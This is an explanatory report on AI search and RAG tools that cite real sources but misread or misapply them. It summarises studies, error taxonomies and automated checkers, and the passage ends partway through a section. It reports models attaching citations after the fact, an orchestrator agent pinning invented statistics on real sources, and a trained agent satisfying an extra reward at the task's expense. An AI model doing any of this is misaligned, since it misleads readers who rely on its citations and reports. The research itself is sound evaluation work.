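# When AI search tools cite real sources but get the analysis wrong

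## What it means to cite a real source and still be wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting likely next words from patterns in a very large body of writing. Without retrieved documents, it answers from what it learned in training. Chatbots that search the web, the AI summaries above ordinary search results, and the research assistants that legal publishers sell to lawyers all use some form of RAG. They usually put links next to their sentences so that readers can check the claims.

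AI search tools link to sources because early chatbots, which had no search, often made up titles, authors and web addresses. A system that works from real documents is less likely to do this, but it can still misread them. It can find the rule that governs a question, link to it and then apply it wrongly. Writers often call all these failures "hallucination". Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses the word for any plausible-looking output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information. The term is so broad that it hides a practical difference in how much work a reader has to do to catch each error.

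In an invented example, section 4 of a town's building code says, "A shed with a floor area of more than 10 square metres requires a permit. This does not apply to a shed that stands for fewer than 30 days." A resident wants to put up a 12 square metre shed for three weeks and asks a chatbot whether she needs a permit. She does not need one, because the shed will stand for fewer than 30 days.

### From the question to the cited answer

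*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares RAG to an open-book exam and warns that any of the smaller steps within RAG can introduce an error.

The system first has to decide whether to search. According to Google's developer documentation, the model judges whether a search would improve the answer and, if so, writes one or more queries. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation also describes the model as choosing whether to search. Errors can therefore occur before the system retrieves any documents. The model may answer from memory, or it may search for "garden shed 12 square metres permit", which omits the three weeks, the detail that decides the case.

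For the search step, many RAG systems split their documents beforehand into short passages, called chunks, and convert each chunk into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the question too and picks the chunks closest to it. Splitting can separate a passage from the context that shows what it is about. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of this kind and catalogued 16 types of error in it. One of their test questions was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", and the search scored it as irrelevant. A search could miss the exception in section 4 for the same reason, because it doesn't mention permits or floor area once it is separated from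 the sentence before it.

A search usually returns more passages than the model will read, so a second program often re-ranks them and forwards only the best. In another of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question was which of two convicted people had the longer sentence. The system found a passage reporting that one had been sentenced to eight years, but it fell below the re-ranker's cut-off, and the model named the other person, who had been sentenced to four. Some newer systems may be able to recover missed passages. OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, can open a page, search within it and refine their queries as they go.

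When the model writes its answer, it may apply the first sentence of section 4 and overlook the second, even if it has been given both. It may also treat a lack of information as evidence that something didn't happen. Asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the model in Leung and colleagues' pipeline replied that the company had raised nothing. The documents contained no information either way, so the model should have declined to answer.

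The citations come last. Google's system returns a record that matches parts of the answer to web pages, and an app can turn that record into links. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature that cites documents supplied by a developer, describes splitting those documents into sentences so that the model can cite exact passages. Anthropic says the citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantees that the cited passage exists, but not that it supports the claim beside it.

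In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) distinguish systems that cite as they write from systems that finish the answer first and then look for documents to support it. In the second kind, the linked document may have played no part in writing the answer.

How much each step contributes will vary from system to system. Leung and colleagues put 3,108 English questions to their pipeline, and an automated grader marked 832 of the answers wrong. Their classifier, also a language model, attributed 229 of these errors to missed passages, 207 to text cut off from its context, 178 to misinterpretation of the retrieved text and only 34 to fabricated content. These figures are rough, since the classifier agreed with human annotators on the type of error only about 40% of the time. When the team cut the documents at sentence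 boundaries and gave the model more passages, wrong answers fell to 534, but misinterpretations fell only from 178 to 164, and fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. In this test, better search did little to improve how the model used the text it was given.

### Four answers about one shed

Suppose the resident gets one of these replies.

| Reply | Conclusion | Status of the citation |
|---|---|---|
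| "Yes. Section 19 requires a permit for every shed." | False | Fabricated source: the code has no section 19 |
| "No, you don't need a permit." | True | Ungrounded: no citation |
| "Yes. Under section 4 a shed of more than 10 square metres needs a permit, and yours is 12." | False | Misgrounded: real rule, wrongly applied |
| "No. Section 4 exempts sheds that stand for fewer than 30 days, and yours will stand for 21." | True | Grounded: the rule supports the reply |

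A fabricated source is a cited document, case or page that does not exist. The resident can catch this one without understanding building law, because she can open the code and see that it has no section 19. Wallat and colleagues call such references "relatively easy to spot", and software can do some of the checking. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) presents a tool that tests whether a web address has ever existed, without reading the page. The same paper reports that models with access to real search results still fabricated 3–13% of the addresses they gave.

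A fabricated fact is a false factual claim that the model made up, with or without a citation. An example would be if the chatbot told the resident that a permit costs 90 euros, when the town charges 40 and no document mentions 90. She would have to find the real fee to notice the error.

The bare "No" is correct, but she cannot know that until she has looked up the rule herself, which is the work she wanted the chatbot to do. The terms grounded, misgrounded and ungrounded come from Magesh and colleagues, whose study at Stanford and Yale tested AI tools for lawyers. They class a correct but uncited answer as incomplete rather than as a hallucination, because it contains no false claim that a source supports it.

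The reply that applies section 4 without its exception is hard to catch. Suppose the resident clicks the link. She finds that section 4 exists and concerns sheds, and that its first sentence gives the 10 square metre limit the chatbot reported. Many people would stop there. To find the error, she has to read the next sentence, see that it is an exception, and compare the 30 days with her own three weeks. That is easy enough in a code of two sentences. In a real one, the exception may be in another chapter, under a heading about temporary structures, and she would have to suspect that it existed before she could look for it. Magesh and colleagues argue that errors of this sort may be more dangerous than invented cases because a reader must open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim.

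The correct reply and the wrong one look alike on the screen, with the same link, section number and tone. A reader can tell them apart only by reading the cited rule to its end, so confirming the correct reply takes the same reading as catching the wrong one.

What the chatbot produced in the bad case is a fabricated analysis: an interpretation, inference or application of a rule that it presents as following from a real cited source, when it does not follow. "Fabricated" implies no intent to deceive. Misgrounded is the wider term, since it covers any claim whose cited source is real but does not support it or does not apply. A link to the town's parking regulations beside a sentence about sheds would be misgrounded as well, but there the model has merely attached the wrong document, and a glance exposes it. (Magesh and colleagues grade grounding only for answers that are already correct,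 so they would mark the bad shed reply simply as incorrect. The word is just as useful for false answers.)

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Citation correctness is whether the cited document supports the statement, and the result depends on how much of the answer the checker considers at once. "A shed of more than 10 square metres needs a permit" matches a sentence in section 4 almost word for word, but "You need a permit" does not follow from that section. Wallat and colleagues distinguish the snippet of text that carries a citation from the underlying claim, which is the full assertion the snippet makes in context. They note that current systems usually attach citations to the snippet. A checker that looks only at the snippet about 10 square metres could pass the bad reply.

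Citation faithfulness is whether the model used the cited document to produce the statement, as opposed to attaching it afterwards. Wallat and colleagues define it formally. A citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if three conditions hold:

- the document is among those the system retrieved;
- the document supports the claim underlying the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the claim.

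A model asked for the capital of Germany would answer "Berlin" from its training, even without any documents. If it then finds a page that agrees and cites it, the citation is correct because the page supports the answer, but unfaithful because the model did not get the answer there. This is called post-rationalisation. The printed answer looks the same as one the model did draw from the page.

This matters even when the answer is right. Suppose the town repeals its 30-day exception. A model that works from section 4 should now answer that the resident needs a permit. A model that relies on a general idea from its training that temporary sheds are exempt could still answer "No" and cite section 4, which no longer supports it. Wallat and colleagues use this kind of change to define a necessary condition for faithfulness. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the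 model should either change its statement or reach it from different evidence or from memory. A reader who sees only one answer can't run that test.

Under the second condition, a model can draw heavily on section 4 and still produce an unfaithful citation if it misreads the section, because faithfulness by definition requires correctness. In looser speech, the model did use the document, but used it badly.

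### Grounded in the text or in the law

Computer scientists generally call an answer grounded if it follows the text that the system supplied to the model, whether or not that text was relevant or accurate. Magesh and colleagues, writing for lawyers, also require that the text be the governing authority. Suppose the search returns the neighbouring town's code, which has the same 10 square metre limit but no exception for temporary sheds. The chatbot reports that code accurately and tells the resident to get a permit. This answer is grounded in the computer scientists' sense but misgrounded under Magesh and colleagues' definition, because the neighbouring town's code does not apply to her garden.

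Both uses of "grounded" are valid. The narrower one covers only the writing step, which helps an engineer see what to repair, while the legal one covers search and writing together, which is closer to what users care about. Confusion arises when a vendor offers "grounded" answers in the narrower sense and a customer assumes the legal one.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) separately scores whether a sentence reflects its source (fidelity) and whether the type of source is credible enough for the subject (suitability). On a medical question, one model may cite a government health agency and another a personal wellness blog, and both may report their sources faithfully. A third score compares the purpose of the source with the need behind the question, so a promotional page cited for a factual query fails even if the citing sentence is accurate. Suitability in this sense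 is still looser than the lawyer's test, because the neighbouring town's code is the right type of source, an official document, even though it is the wrong law.

### Two cases at the edge

Sometimes the source itself is wrong. If the town's help page misprints "30 days" as "13 days", a chatbot that relies on it will tell the resident that her three-week shed needs a permit. The answer is false even though the citation is correct. Calling this a fabricated analysis would be unfair, because the model added nothing of its own. Checking the answer against the help page will not expose the error, so she needs a second source, in this case the code.

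A single error can involve both a bad source and a misreading of it. Shao describes how Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, cited an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers as though it were fact. The satire was a bad source, but the summary also misread it, because satire does not assert what it describes. Google grouped the two kinds of error in *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 statement, which said that the feature generally does not "hallucinate" and that its mistakes usually come from misinterpreting queries, misinterpreting a nuance of language on the web, or a lack of good information. This defence works only if hallucination means making things up from nothing. A system that misinterprets the language of a real page can end up citing that page for something it does not support.

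The other edge case is an answer in which every sentence is true, such as "Section 4 requires a permit for sheds of more than 10 square metres. Your shed is 12 square metres." The chatbot doesn't say that the resident needs a permit, but she will conclude that she does because the answer leaves out the exception. The bad reply in the table states that false conclusion outright, but the effect on her is the same, and in both cases she has to read the whole section to correct the error.

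Researchers do not agree on how to count such an answer. Leung and colleagues would classify it as incomplete, meaning that it is correct and comes from the documents but lacks critical details. Seo and colleagues include a claim stripped of a critical qualifier among the distortions their fidelity scale is meant to capture. Magesh and colleagues mark an answer as correct if its information is right, even if it does not fully address the question. The same two sentences about the shed could therefore count as correct in one study and as a distortion in another.

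## Laboratory studies of how models read, combine and cite documents

The chatbot that wrongly told the resident to get a permit had the right section of the building code. Researchers study failures like this by building their own question-answering systems or examining open ones. They know what every document contains and can see which passages reached the model, so they can tell whether the search missed the right passage or the model misread it.

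### How the right document leads to a wrong answer

A model may rely on what it learned in training even when a document contradicts it. In a variant of the Berlin example, Wallat and colleagues imagine that the system retrieves a document naming Bonn as the capital of Germany, but the model still answers "Berlin" and cites that document. The answer is true here, but it would be false if the facts had changed since the model's training, as with the repealed shed exception.

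A model can also apply a method from its training that the documents do not justify. Leung and colleagues asked their pipeline for a company's total liabilities at the end of 2019. The model started with $150 million, subtracted amounts for an acquisition, a financing round and an investment, added $15 million for a restructuring, and arrived at $85 million. The documents contained too little information to work out the total, so the model should have declined to answer. The reply looks careful because it shows its arithmetic.

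Other errors start when the system cuts a document into chunks. One document in the same test set reported that Sunrise Holidays had introduced an online booking platform in April 2019, and its next sentence began with "The launch of this user-friendly platform". The system cut the document between these sentences and gave the model only the second. That sentence didn't say which platform it meant, so the model replied that the platform was "not specified", although the document had identified it one sentence earlier. In the shed case, a similar cut could leave the model with the permit rule but without its exception.

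A model can also make a synthesis error, in which it reports separate passages accurately but combines them into something false. Leung and colleagues asked a model what sentences two courts had given to two defendants, Q. Ruiz and M. Ward. It answered that Ward had received four years and that Ruiz "has the right to appeal this judgment within 30 days". Ward's sentence was correct, but "this judgment" ties Ruiz to Ward's case, and the answer omits Ruiz's five-year sentence. The same error can attach medical evidence to the wrong drug or lead to a misread court holding.

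The model also makes mistakes when the documents don't contain the answer. It can take missing information to mean that something didn't happen, as when it replied that a company had raised nothing in December 2018. Asked where a company called Retail Emporium traded its shares, it answered the New York Stock Exchange. Leung and colleagues trace this answer to irrelevant passages that mentioned New York.

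Models can get numbers wrong even when their conclusions are right. The model correctly answered that a company called InnovateTech had reduced its liabilities more than a competitor, but it added two figures from the text and gave the reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million. In another comparison, it treated December 2021 as earlier than October 2021.

### Eight errors at the writing stage

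Nearly all of these examples come from the taxonomy that Leung and colleagues published in October 2025. Eight of its 16 error types belong to the generation stage, where the model writes the answer. The table shows how often their automated classifier chose each type, before and after they improved chunking and search.

| Error type | What the model does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Misuses or misrepresents the retrieved text | 178 | 164 |
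| Fabricated content | Adds information that has no support | 34 | 53 |
| Incomplete answer | Leaves out critical details | 17 | 26 |
| Numerical error | Miscalculates or misreports figures | 16 | 19 |
| Contextual misalignment | Gives related facts that do not answer the question | 14 | 8 |
| Abstention failure | Answers when it should decline | 6 | 5 |
| Parametric overreliance | Uses knowledge from training instead of the documents | 4 | 0 |
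| Chronological inconsistency | Confuses dates or the order of events | 3 | 13 |
| All generation errors | | 272 | 288 |

Although the total number of wrong answers fell, generation errors rose slightly. Part of that rise may come from the classifier, which attributes an error to generation whenever enough of the relevant text reached the model. A pipeline that forwards more passages will meet this condition more often. The classifier also tends to overcount generation errors in general. When Leung and colleagues reviewed 377 errors by hand, they attributed 93 to generation, while the classifier attributed 122. The table therefore probably overstates the share of errors that start in generation.

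Parametric overreliance is rare in the table because the questions concern companies, court cases and patients that the model's training data was unlikely to cover. The model therefore had little learned information to rely on. The risk should be greater on well-known subjects, where the model has already learned an answer.

### Citing a document without using it

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation, in which a model adds citations to an answer it already had. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents, on 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries that Wikipedia can answer. For each question, the system retrieved 30 passages, re-ranked them and gave the model the best five.

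One question was who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. The model answered Carl Weathers and cited two of its documents. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about the 1974 State of the Union Address and put it in with the other documents. When they asked again, the model gave the same answer but also cited the altered passage, which contained no information about the film.

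The researchers repeated this with three kinds of document and excluded cases in which the model did not reproduce its original statement. When they planted the phrase in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% (273 of 476) for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% (290 of 525) for documents it had cited for another statement.

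The paper's abstract presents the highest of these rates as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", which is easy to misread. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that drew a citation under the most favourable condition. It does not measure how often Command R+ produces unfaithful citations when the documents have not been tampered with.

The experiment shows that a matching phrase is often enough for the model to cite a document, even when the surrounding text is about something else. It does not show that the model answered from memory. The model may have taken the actor's name from a genuine document and then cited every other document that contained the name. In that case, the citations to the genuine documents could be faithful and only the extra one would be spurious.

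Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the doctored documents could have supplied the answers. Given only a doctored document, the model reproduced its statement in 14–21% of cases, compared with 30% or more when it had the documents it originally cited. The researchers had expected a figure near zero, and suggest that the model may have answered from memory or that the planted words acted as a hint. The experiment used a single model and a fairly small set of questions, so it shows that the behaviour exists but gives little idea of how common it is elsewhere. In the ordinary runs, Command R+ never cited a document it had not received, so a check for fabricated sources would have passed all of its answers.

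In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to find out what triggers a citation. They gave it simple factual questions with one document each, and told it to cite the document only if it had taken information from it. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similarly structured sentence about something else.

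As a model processes text, its layers compute large sets of numbers called activations. Van Dort and Heuss copied activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence. Let D be the model's score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop. When they copied activations from the run with the relevant document into the run with the irrelevant one, the effect was:

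(D after patching − D with irrelevant document) ÷ (D with relevant document − D with irrelevant document)

A result of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a result of 1 means that it fully restored the tendency to cite.

Many components contributed to the decision to cite, and none controlled it alone. Citing was much easier to break than to restore. Corrupting one component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, while repairing a single component typically restored only 10–30%. The process seems to begin by matching names. An early layer marks "Uganda" in the document, and later layers carry this information to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was the same in both runs, swapping the activations at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected.

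This supports Wallat and colleagues' account only in part. Both experiments suggest that a superficial word match can produce a citation, although the planted phrases matched the answer and the names in the later study matched the question. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model arrived at its answer, so they cannot tell whether it used the document or answered from memory and added the citation afterwards, which is post-rationalisation. The irrelevant documents in their study were also about other subjects, so the model could easily pick the right document by matching names. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would be a harder test.

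They also tried strengthening the components they had identified. On the simple questions, this restored over 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to only 2.4%. Making a model cite more readily evidently does little to help it choose the right sources.

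### Errors that pass from one agent to another

Deep research systems divide their work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. Typically a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, because each agent can distort what it passes on.

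The usual way to check such a report is to compare each sentence with the web pages it cites. That can reveal an error but not the agent responsible. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each agent's output with the material that the same agent received. If the orchestrator accurately repeats a false note from the researcher, the researcher gets the blame. An automated judge puts up to four questions to each sentence and stops at the first failure:

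- Does the agent's input fully support the sentence? If not, the error is a hallucination.
- Do the parts of the input that carry citations support it on their own? If not, the agent has relied on uncited input.
- Does the sentence carry a citation? If not, it is an uncited output.
- Do its citations cover the material it draws on? If not, it has insufficient citations.

When an agent copies a passage word for word, the judge checks only whether the extract has lost necessary context. On a sample of 50 sentences, the judge chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

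"Hallucination" here includes sentences that the input only partly supports, so misread sources and invented facts fall into the same class. The results therefore cannot show how many of the errors are fabricated analyses.

The team applied this method to three open-source systems that topped a public leaderboard in May 2026. They used 20 research tasks and sampled 110 to 200 outputs from each system. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained a mistake of any class.

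| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher (word-for-word extracts) | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter (writes chapters) | – | 61.6 | – |
| Planner | 22.0 | – | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

The agents with the lowest error rates handle one document at a time. MS-Agent's searcher summarises a single page and almost never errs, whereas AI-Q's searcher summarises everything a query returns and errs in most of its sentences. This fits the idea that combining sources is harder than reporting one, but the systems also run on different models, which could also explain the difference.

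Many of these mistakes never reach the reader, because the final report leaves out much of what the agents write. Hirsch and colleagues therefore traced the unsupported sentences in the finished reports back to their origin. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator makes relatively few mistakes per sentence, but it is the last to work on the text.

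Most of the errors in the AI-Q and MS-Agent reports were citation faults, such as a missing link. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and about 11% in MS-Agent's, but 95% in TrajectoryKit's, where the orchestrator repeatedly attached a precise, invented statistic to a real source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model than the other two systems use for their orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains more of the hallucinations than the way TrajectoryKit divides the work, but they did not test that by running one system with different models.

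Two repairs to AI-Q each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 65% to 70%. One told the orchestrator, in its instructions, not to use information without a citation. The other replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the original pages. With 50 tasks and standard errors of 3 to 4 points, these gains could be partly chance. The extracts also raised the share of relevant citations from 88% to 94%, which is consistent with the low error rate for word-for-word extracts in the table.

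### The right answer with the wrong source

A model can answer correctly and still cite the wrong part of a document. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested 20 models for this error. They used an automated process to create 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents in English and Chinese, which average about 41 pages. With each answer, the model had to return the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supports it.

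The process hid one piece of evidence at a time from a strong model and counted a piece as crucial if the model could no longer answer the question without it. It also dropped any question that a model could answer without seeing a document, so models should seldom be able to answer the remaining questions from memory alone.

Strict Attributed Accuracy, the main measure in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026), gives credit only when both the answer and its evidence pass. The answer passes if a judge model scores it at least 4 out of 5. The evidence passes if the judge scores its relevance at least 4 out of 5, or if the model's boxes match at least 60% of the crucial pieces of evidence. A box matches if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the total area that the two cover.

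Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview had the highest strict score, 76.0%. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher for its answers (87.1 out of 100, against 86.1) but only 59.0% on the strict measure. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 for its answers and 17.5% on the strict measure. These three models would have looked about equal if only their answers had been scored. No open model exceeded 22.5% on the strict measure.

Ma and colleagues conclude that models often ground correct answers in the wrong passages. Liu and colleagues suspected that some of the models had found the right passage but could not express its position as coordinates. They asked six open models to answer 719 of the benchmark's questions and quote their evidence instead of giving coordinates. Separate software then matched each quotation to a region of the page. The share of correct answers that lacked adequate evidence fell from 82–97% with coordinates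 to 39–65% with quotations, while the quality of the answers hardly changed.

Roughly half of the apparent failure in these six models came from how the benchmark asked them to point to evidence. The remaining half is still a high rate of misgrounded answers. Liu and colleagues did not test the Gemini or GPT models, so it is unclear how much of the gap between those two would remain after the same change.

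### Rewarding a model for using its evidence

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it while ignoring the documents it retrieves. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured this problem and tried to correct it through training.

Researchers examined agents that write out their reasoning between searches. A judge model decided whether each piece of reasoning made proper use of the passages just retrieved. On HotpotQA, an agent called Search-R1 passed this check 56% of the time and one called DeSA-7B passed 16% of the time, yet their answers were almost equally accurate, at 43% and 42%.

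Zhou and colleagues then trained a new version of Search-R1 with a reward of this form:

R = R(answer) + 0.05 × R(evidence) + 0.02 × R(conclusion)

The first term rewards a correct answer, the second rewards reasoning that uses the retrieved text, and the third rewards a final answer that appears in the reasoning just before it. The second and third terms, which were extra, took effect only after the first pass through the training data. In a separate trial with just the evidence term, applying it from the start produced a higher score for evidence use than delaying it (0.77 against 0.70) but lower accuracy (43.3% against 44.7%). The researchers think the model learned to satisfy the extra reward and did worse on the task as a result.

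With both extra terms, the average score for evidence use across seven sets of questions rose from 0.608 to 0.693, and the score for whether answers followed from the reasoning rose from 0.808 to 0.870. These are relative gains of about 14% and 7.7%. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.5%. On one set of multi-step questions, the score for evidence use barely moved, from 0.349 to 0.356.

The same model that gave the evidence reward during training also graded evidence use afterwards, so the agent may partly have learned to produce what that grader scores highly. This is possible because the grader's judgments matched a human's on only 91 of 100 examples. The gain in accuracy does not depend on the grader, but it is small.

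Liu and colleagues avoided that problem by using one judge for training and a different one for testing. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for correct answers with good supporting quotations, and its strict score rose from 22.4% to 33.8%. Both teams rewarded agreement between the text and the evidence, which differs from citation faithfulness because a model could earn the reward by answering from memory and then writing reasoning, or choosing a quotation, that fits the retrieved passage.

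### Why laboratory rates do not carry over to products

None of these percentages is the chance that a commercial assistant's answer will misread a source. Each has a different denominator. Misinterpretation made up about a fifth of the errors in Leung and colleagues' first run but affected fewer than 6% of questions. The 57% from Wallat and colleagues applies only where someone has planted a phrase. Hirsch and colleagues' rates for individual agents are based on sentences that may never appear in a report.

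The materials also differ from ordinary use. Ma and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without a document, so their set is harder than a typical mix. Zhou and colleagues' agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and several of the experiments used models much smaller than those behind the leading commercial assistants. A stronger model may misread less often. But a product that searches the live web will find outdated pages, satire and advertising, and Leung and colleagues deliberately excluded faults in the source documents from their taxonomy. The error rate in a product could therefore be lower or higher than in the laboratory. Measuring it requires testing the product itself, with questions that people really ask and graders who can recognise a wrong answer.

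## Tests in which a wrong answer passes automated checks

Graders who can recognise a wrong answer are expensive, and there is a lot to grade. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that one of Google's deep research agents gave an average of 113 web addresses per question in tests. Developers and researchers therefore leave much of the checking to software, usually another language model. Such a checker catches many errors, but it can give a fabricated analysis a perfect score.

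### How a checker grades an answer

The simplest check is whether a link works. When three models could use a tool to test links as they answered, the share of broken links in their final answers fell below 1%. A second check is whether the linked page is about the right subject, and a third is whether it supports the claim beside it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) applied all three to research reports from 14 models. The links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on the third check, factual accuracy. When the models searched more, accuracy fell while the other two measures held steady, so a developer who tracked only those two would have missed the decline.

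Checking for support takes several steps. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) prints the instructions that its checker gives to a language model, and they follow a common pattern:

1. Split the answer into single claims that can each be true or false alone. The model must separate two halves of a sentence if one could be right and the other wrong, and it must keep names, dates, quantities and negations.
2. Pair each claim with a text. Some checkers use only the passage that the answer cites, while this one uses everything the search returned.
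3. Ask a model whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or contains too little information to decide.
4. Add up the verdicts.

If an automated checker compares a claim with everything the search returned, the claim can pass even though its citation points to the wrong page. The checker in *CompareDR* (2026) avoids this by giving two verdicts, one on whether the cited source supports the claim and one on whether all the evidence supports it. Its instructions forbid the model to use the additional sources to make up for a bad citation.

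The third step depends on what counts as support. Many checkers use natural language inference (NLI), a technique that scores whether one text follows from another or conflicts with it. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, found that unsupported claims were the most common fault and the one that NLI scoring was worst at detecting. An invented finding often doesn't conflict with the source, because the source doesn't mention the matter.

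Splitting seems to cause less trouble. Reviewers checked by hand how *VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary answers, split 120 segments of text. They found problems in 11, such as a slight change of meaning or an "it" with nothing to refer to. Correcting these problems barely changed the scores.

### From a rate per claim to a rate per answer

FActScore, an influential checker from 2023, reports the proportion of claims that a source supports. But a reader who acts on an answer usually needs all of it to be right, which can be unlikely even when the score is high. If an answer contains n claims and each is supported with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all are supported is pⁿ. For 20 claims at p = 0.95, that is about 36%, so nearly two answers in three would contain at least one unsupported claim.

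*Averaging Bias* (2026) split the sentences of two collections of summaries into claims and found an average of 4.7 claims per sentence in one and 5.0 in the other. At that density, a four-sentence answer would contain about 20 claims. For 95% of such answers to be free of unsupported claims, each claim would need about a 99.7% probability of being supported.

Errors probably cluster rather than occur independently, since one misread document can spoil several claims. Suppose that 5% of all claims are unsupported and every answer has 20 claims. If the errors are spread evenly, each answer contains exactly one and no answer is fully supported. If every claim in 5% of the answers is unsupported, the other 95% of answers are fully supported. The rate per claim is the same in both cases, so a reader can infer very little from it about how many answers to trust.

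*EvoTrustRAG* counts an answer as failed if even one claim fails. This is strict, but it treats a wrong publication year as seriously as a wrong dose. *VetScore* addresses that problem by weighting its verdicts by risk. Both methods still rely on verdicts for individual claims, and an answer can mislead even when every claim is judged "supported".

### Real evidence about the wrong drug

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes clinical answers that present evidence about one drug as evidence about another. The documents exist, and the answers report their findings accurately, but the documents are about drug Y when the question was about drug X.

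In an invented example, a doctor asks whether drug X prevents migraine. The search finds a description of drug X and a trial of drug Y, which works in a similar way. The assistant replies: "Drug X blocks a receptor involved in migraine. In a 24-week trial of 412 adults, monthly migraine days fell by 5.1, against 2.3 on placebo. The most common side effect was nausea." A checker might grade this reply as follows.

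| Claim after splitting | Cited document | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X blocks a receptor involved in migraine | Description of drug X | Supported |
| A 24-week trial enrolled 412 adults | Trial of drug Y | Supported |
| Monthly migraine days fell by 5.1, against 2.3 on placebo | Trial of drug Y | Supported |
| The most common side effect was nausea | Trial of drug Y | Supported |

The reply scores four out of four, and the doctor believes that a trial has shown drug X to work. The last three claims don't name a drug, so the checker has no name to compare with the document. If the splitting step had produced "Drug X reduced monthly migraine days by 5.1", a careful judge should have rejected the claim. *EvoTrustRAG*'s instructions, for instance, require the claim and the text to concern the same entity. The assistant's phrasing can therefore determine whether such a checker catches the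 error.

Caruzzo and colleagues measured the problem in 13 models with a factorial benchmark, which varies several conditions in combination to separate their effects. Under the most adversarial conditions, the models used the wrong drug's evidence in 8% to 87% of cases. Models trained further on medical or biomedical text did so in up to 86.7% of cases, and the researchers conclude that specialisation made the failure worse. These conditions were meant to provoke the error, so the rates don't measure how often a doctor would encounter it.

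To find the cause, the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The wrong-drug answers disappeared, but the models still did not answer correctly or admit that they had no evidence. All the remaining failures were confabulations, in which a model makes up content. The same gap in the evidence seems to produce either error, depending on whether the documents include another drug's trial. A checker can at least catch an invented trial, because no document contains it.

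To get a more realistic rate, Caruzzo and colleagues tested a RAG system already in use on 740 drug-disease pairs. The system presented another drug's evidence in 7.8% of cases overall and in 13.6% for recently approved drugs. The higher figure fits the proposed cause, since a new drug has fewer trials of its own for a search to find. These rates come from one system, and others may do better or worse.

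A proposed additional check tests whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Measured against human judgments, it caught 98.7% of the answers that used evidence for the wrong drug (its recall), and 97.0% of the answers it flagged had that fault (its precision). If 78 of every 1,000 answers had the fault, the check would, at these rates, catch 77 of them and wrongly flag about two other answers.

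Caruzzo and colleagues say that no existing framework includes such a check. It looks easy to add, at least for drugs, which have distinct names. Other mismatches are harder to define. For example, a trial of drug X in adults may not apply to a child, even though the drug name matches. If someone adapted the check to compare towns, it would catch a chatbot that cited the neighbouring town's building code for the resident's shed. It would not catch the reply that applied section 4 without its exception, because section 4 was the right rule from the right town.

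### Expert grades for search, selection and writing

A single score for an answer doesn't show which stage failed. In an evaluation published in November 2025, eighteen medical experts separately graded three stages of medical RAG: finding passages, selecting evidence from them and writing the answer. They made 80,502 judgments on 800 answers by two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the 200 questions came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question once with retrieved passages and once without.

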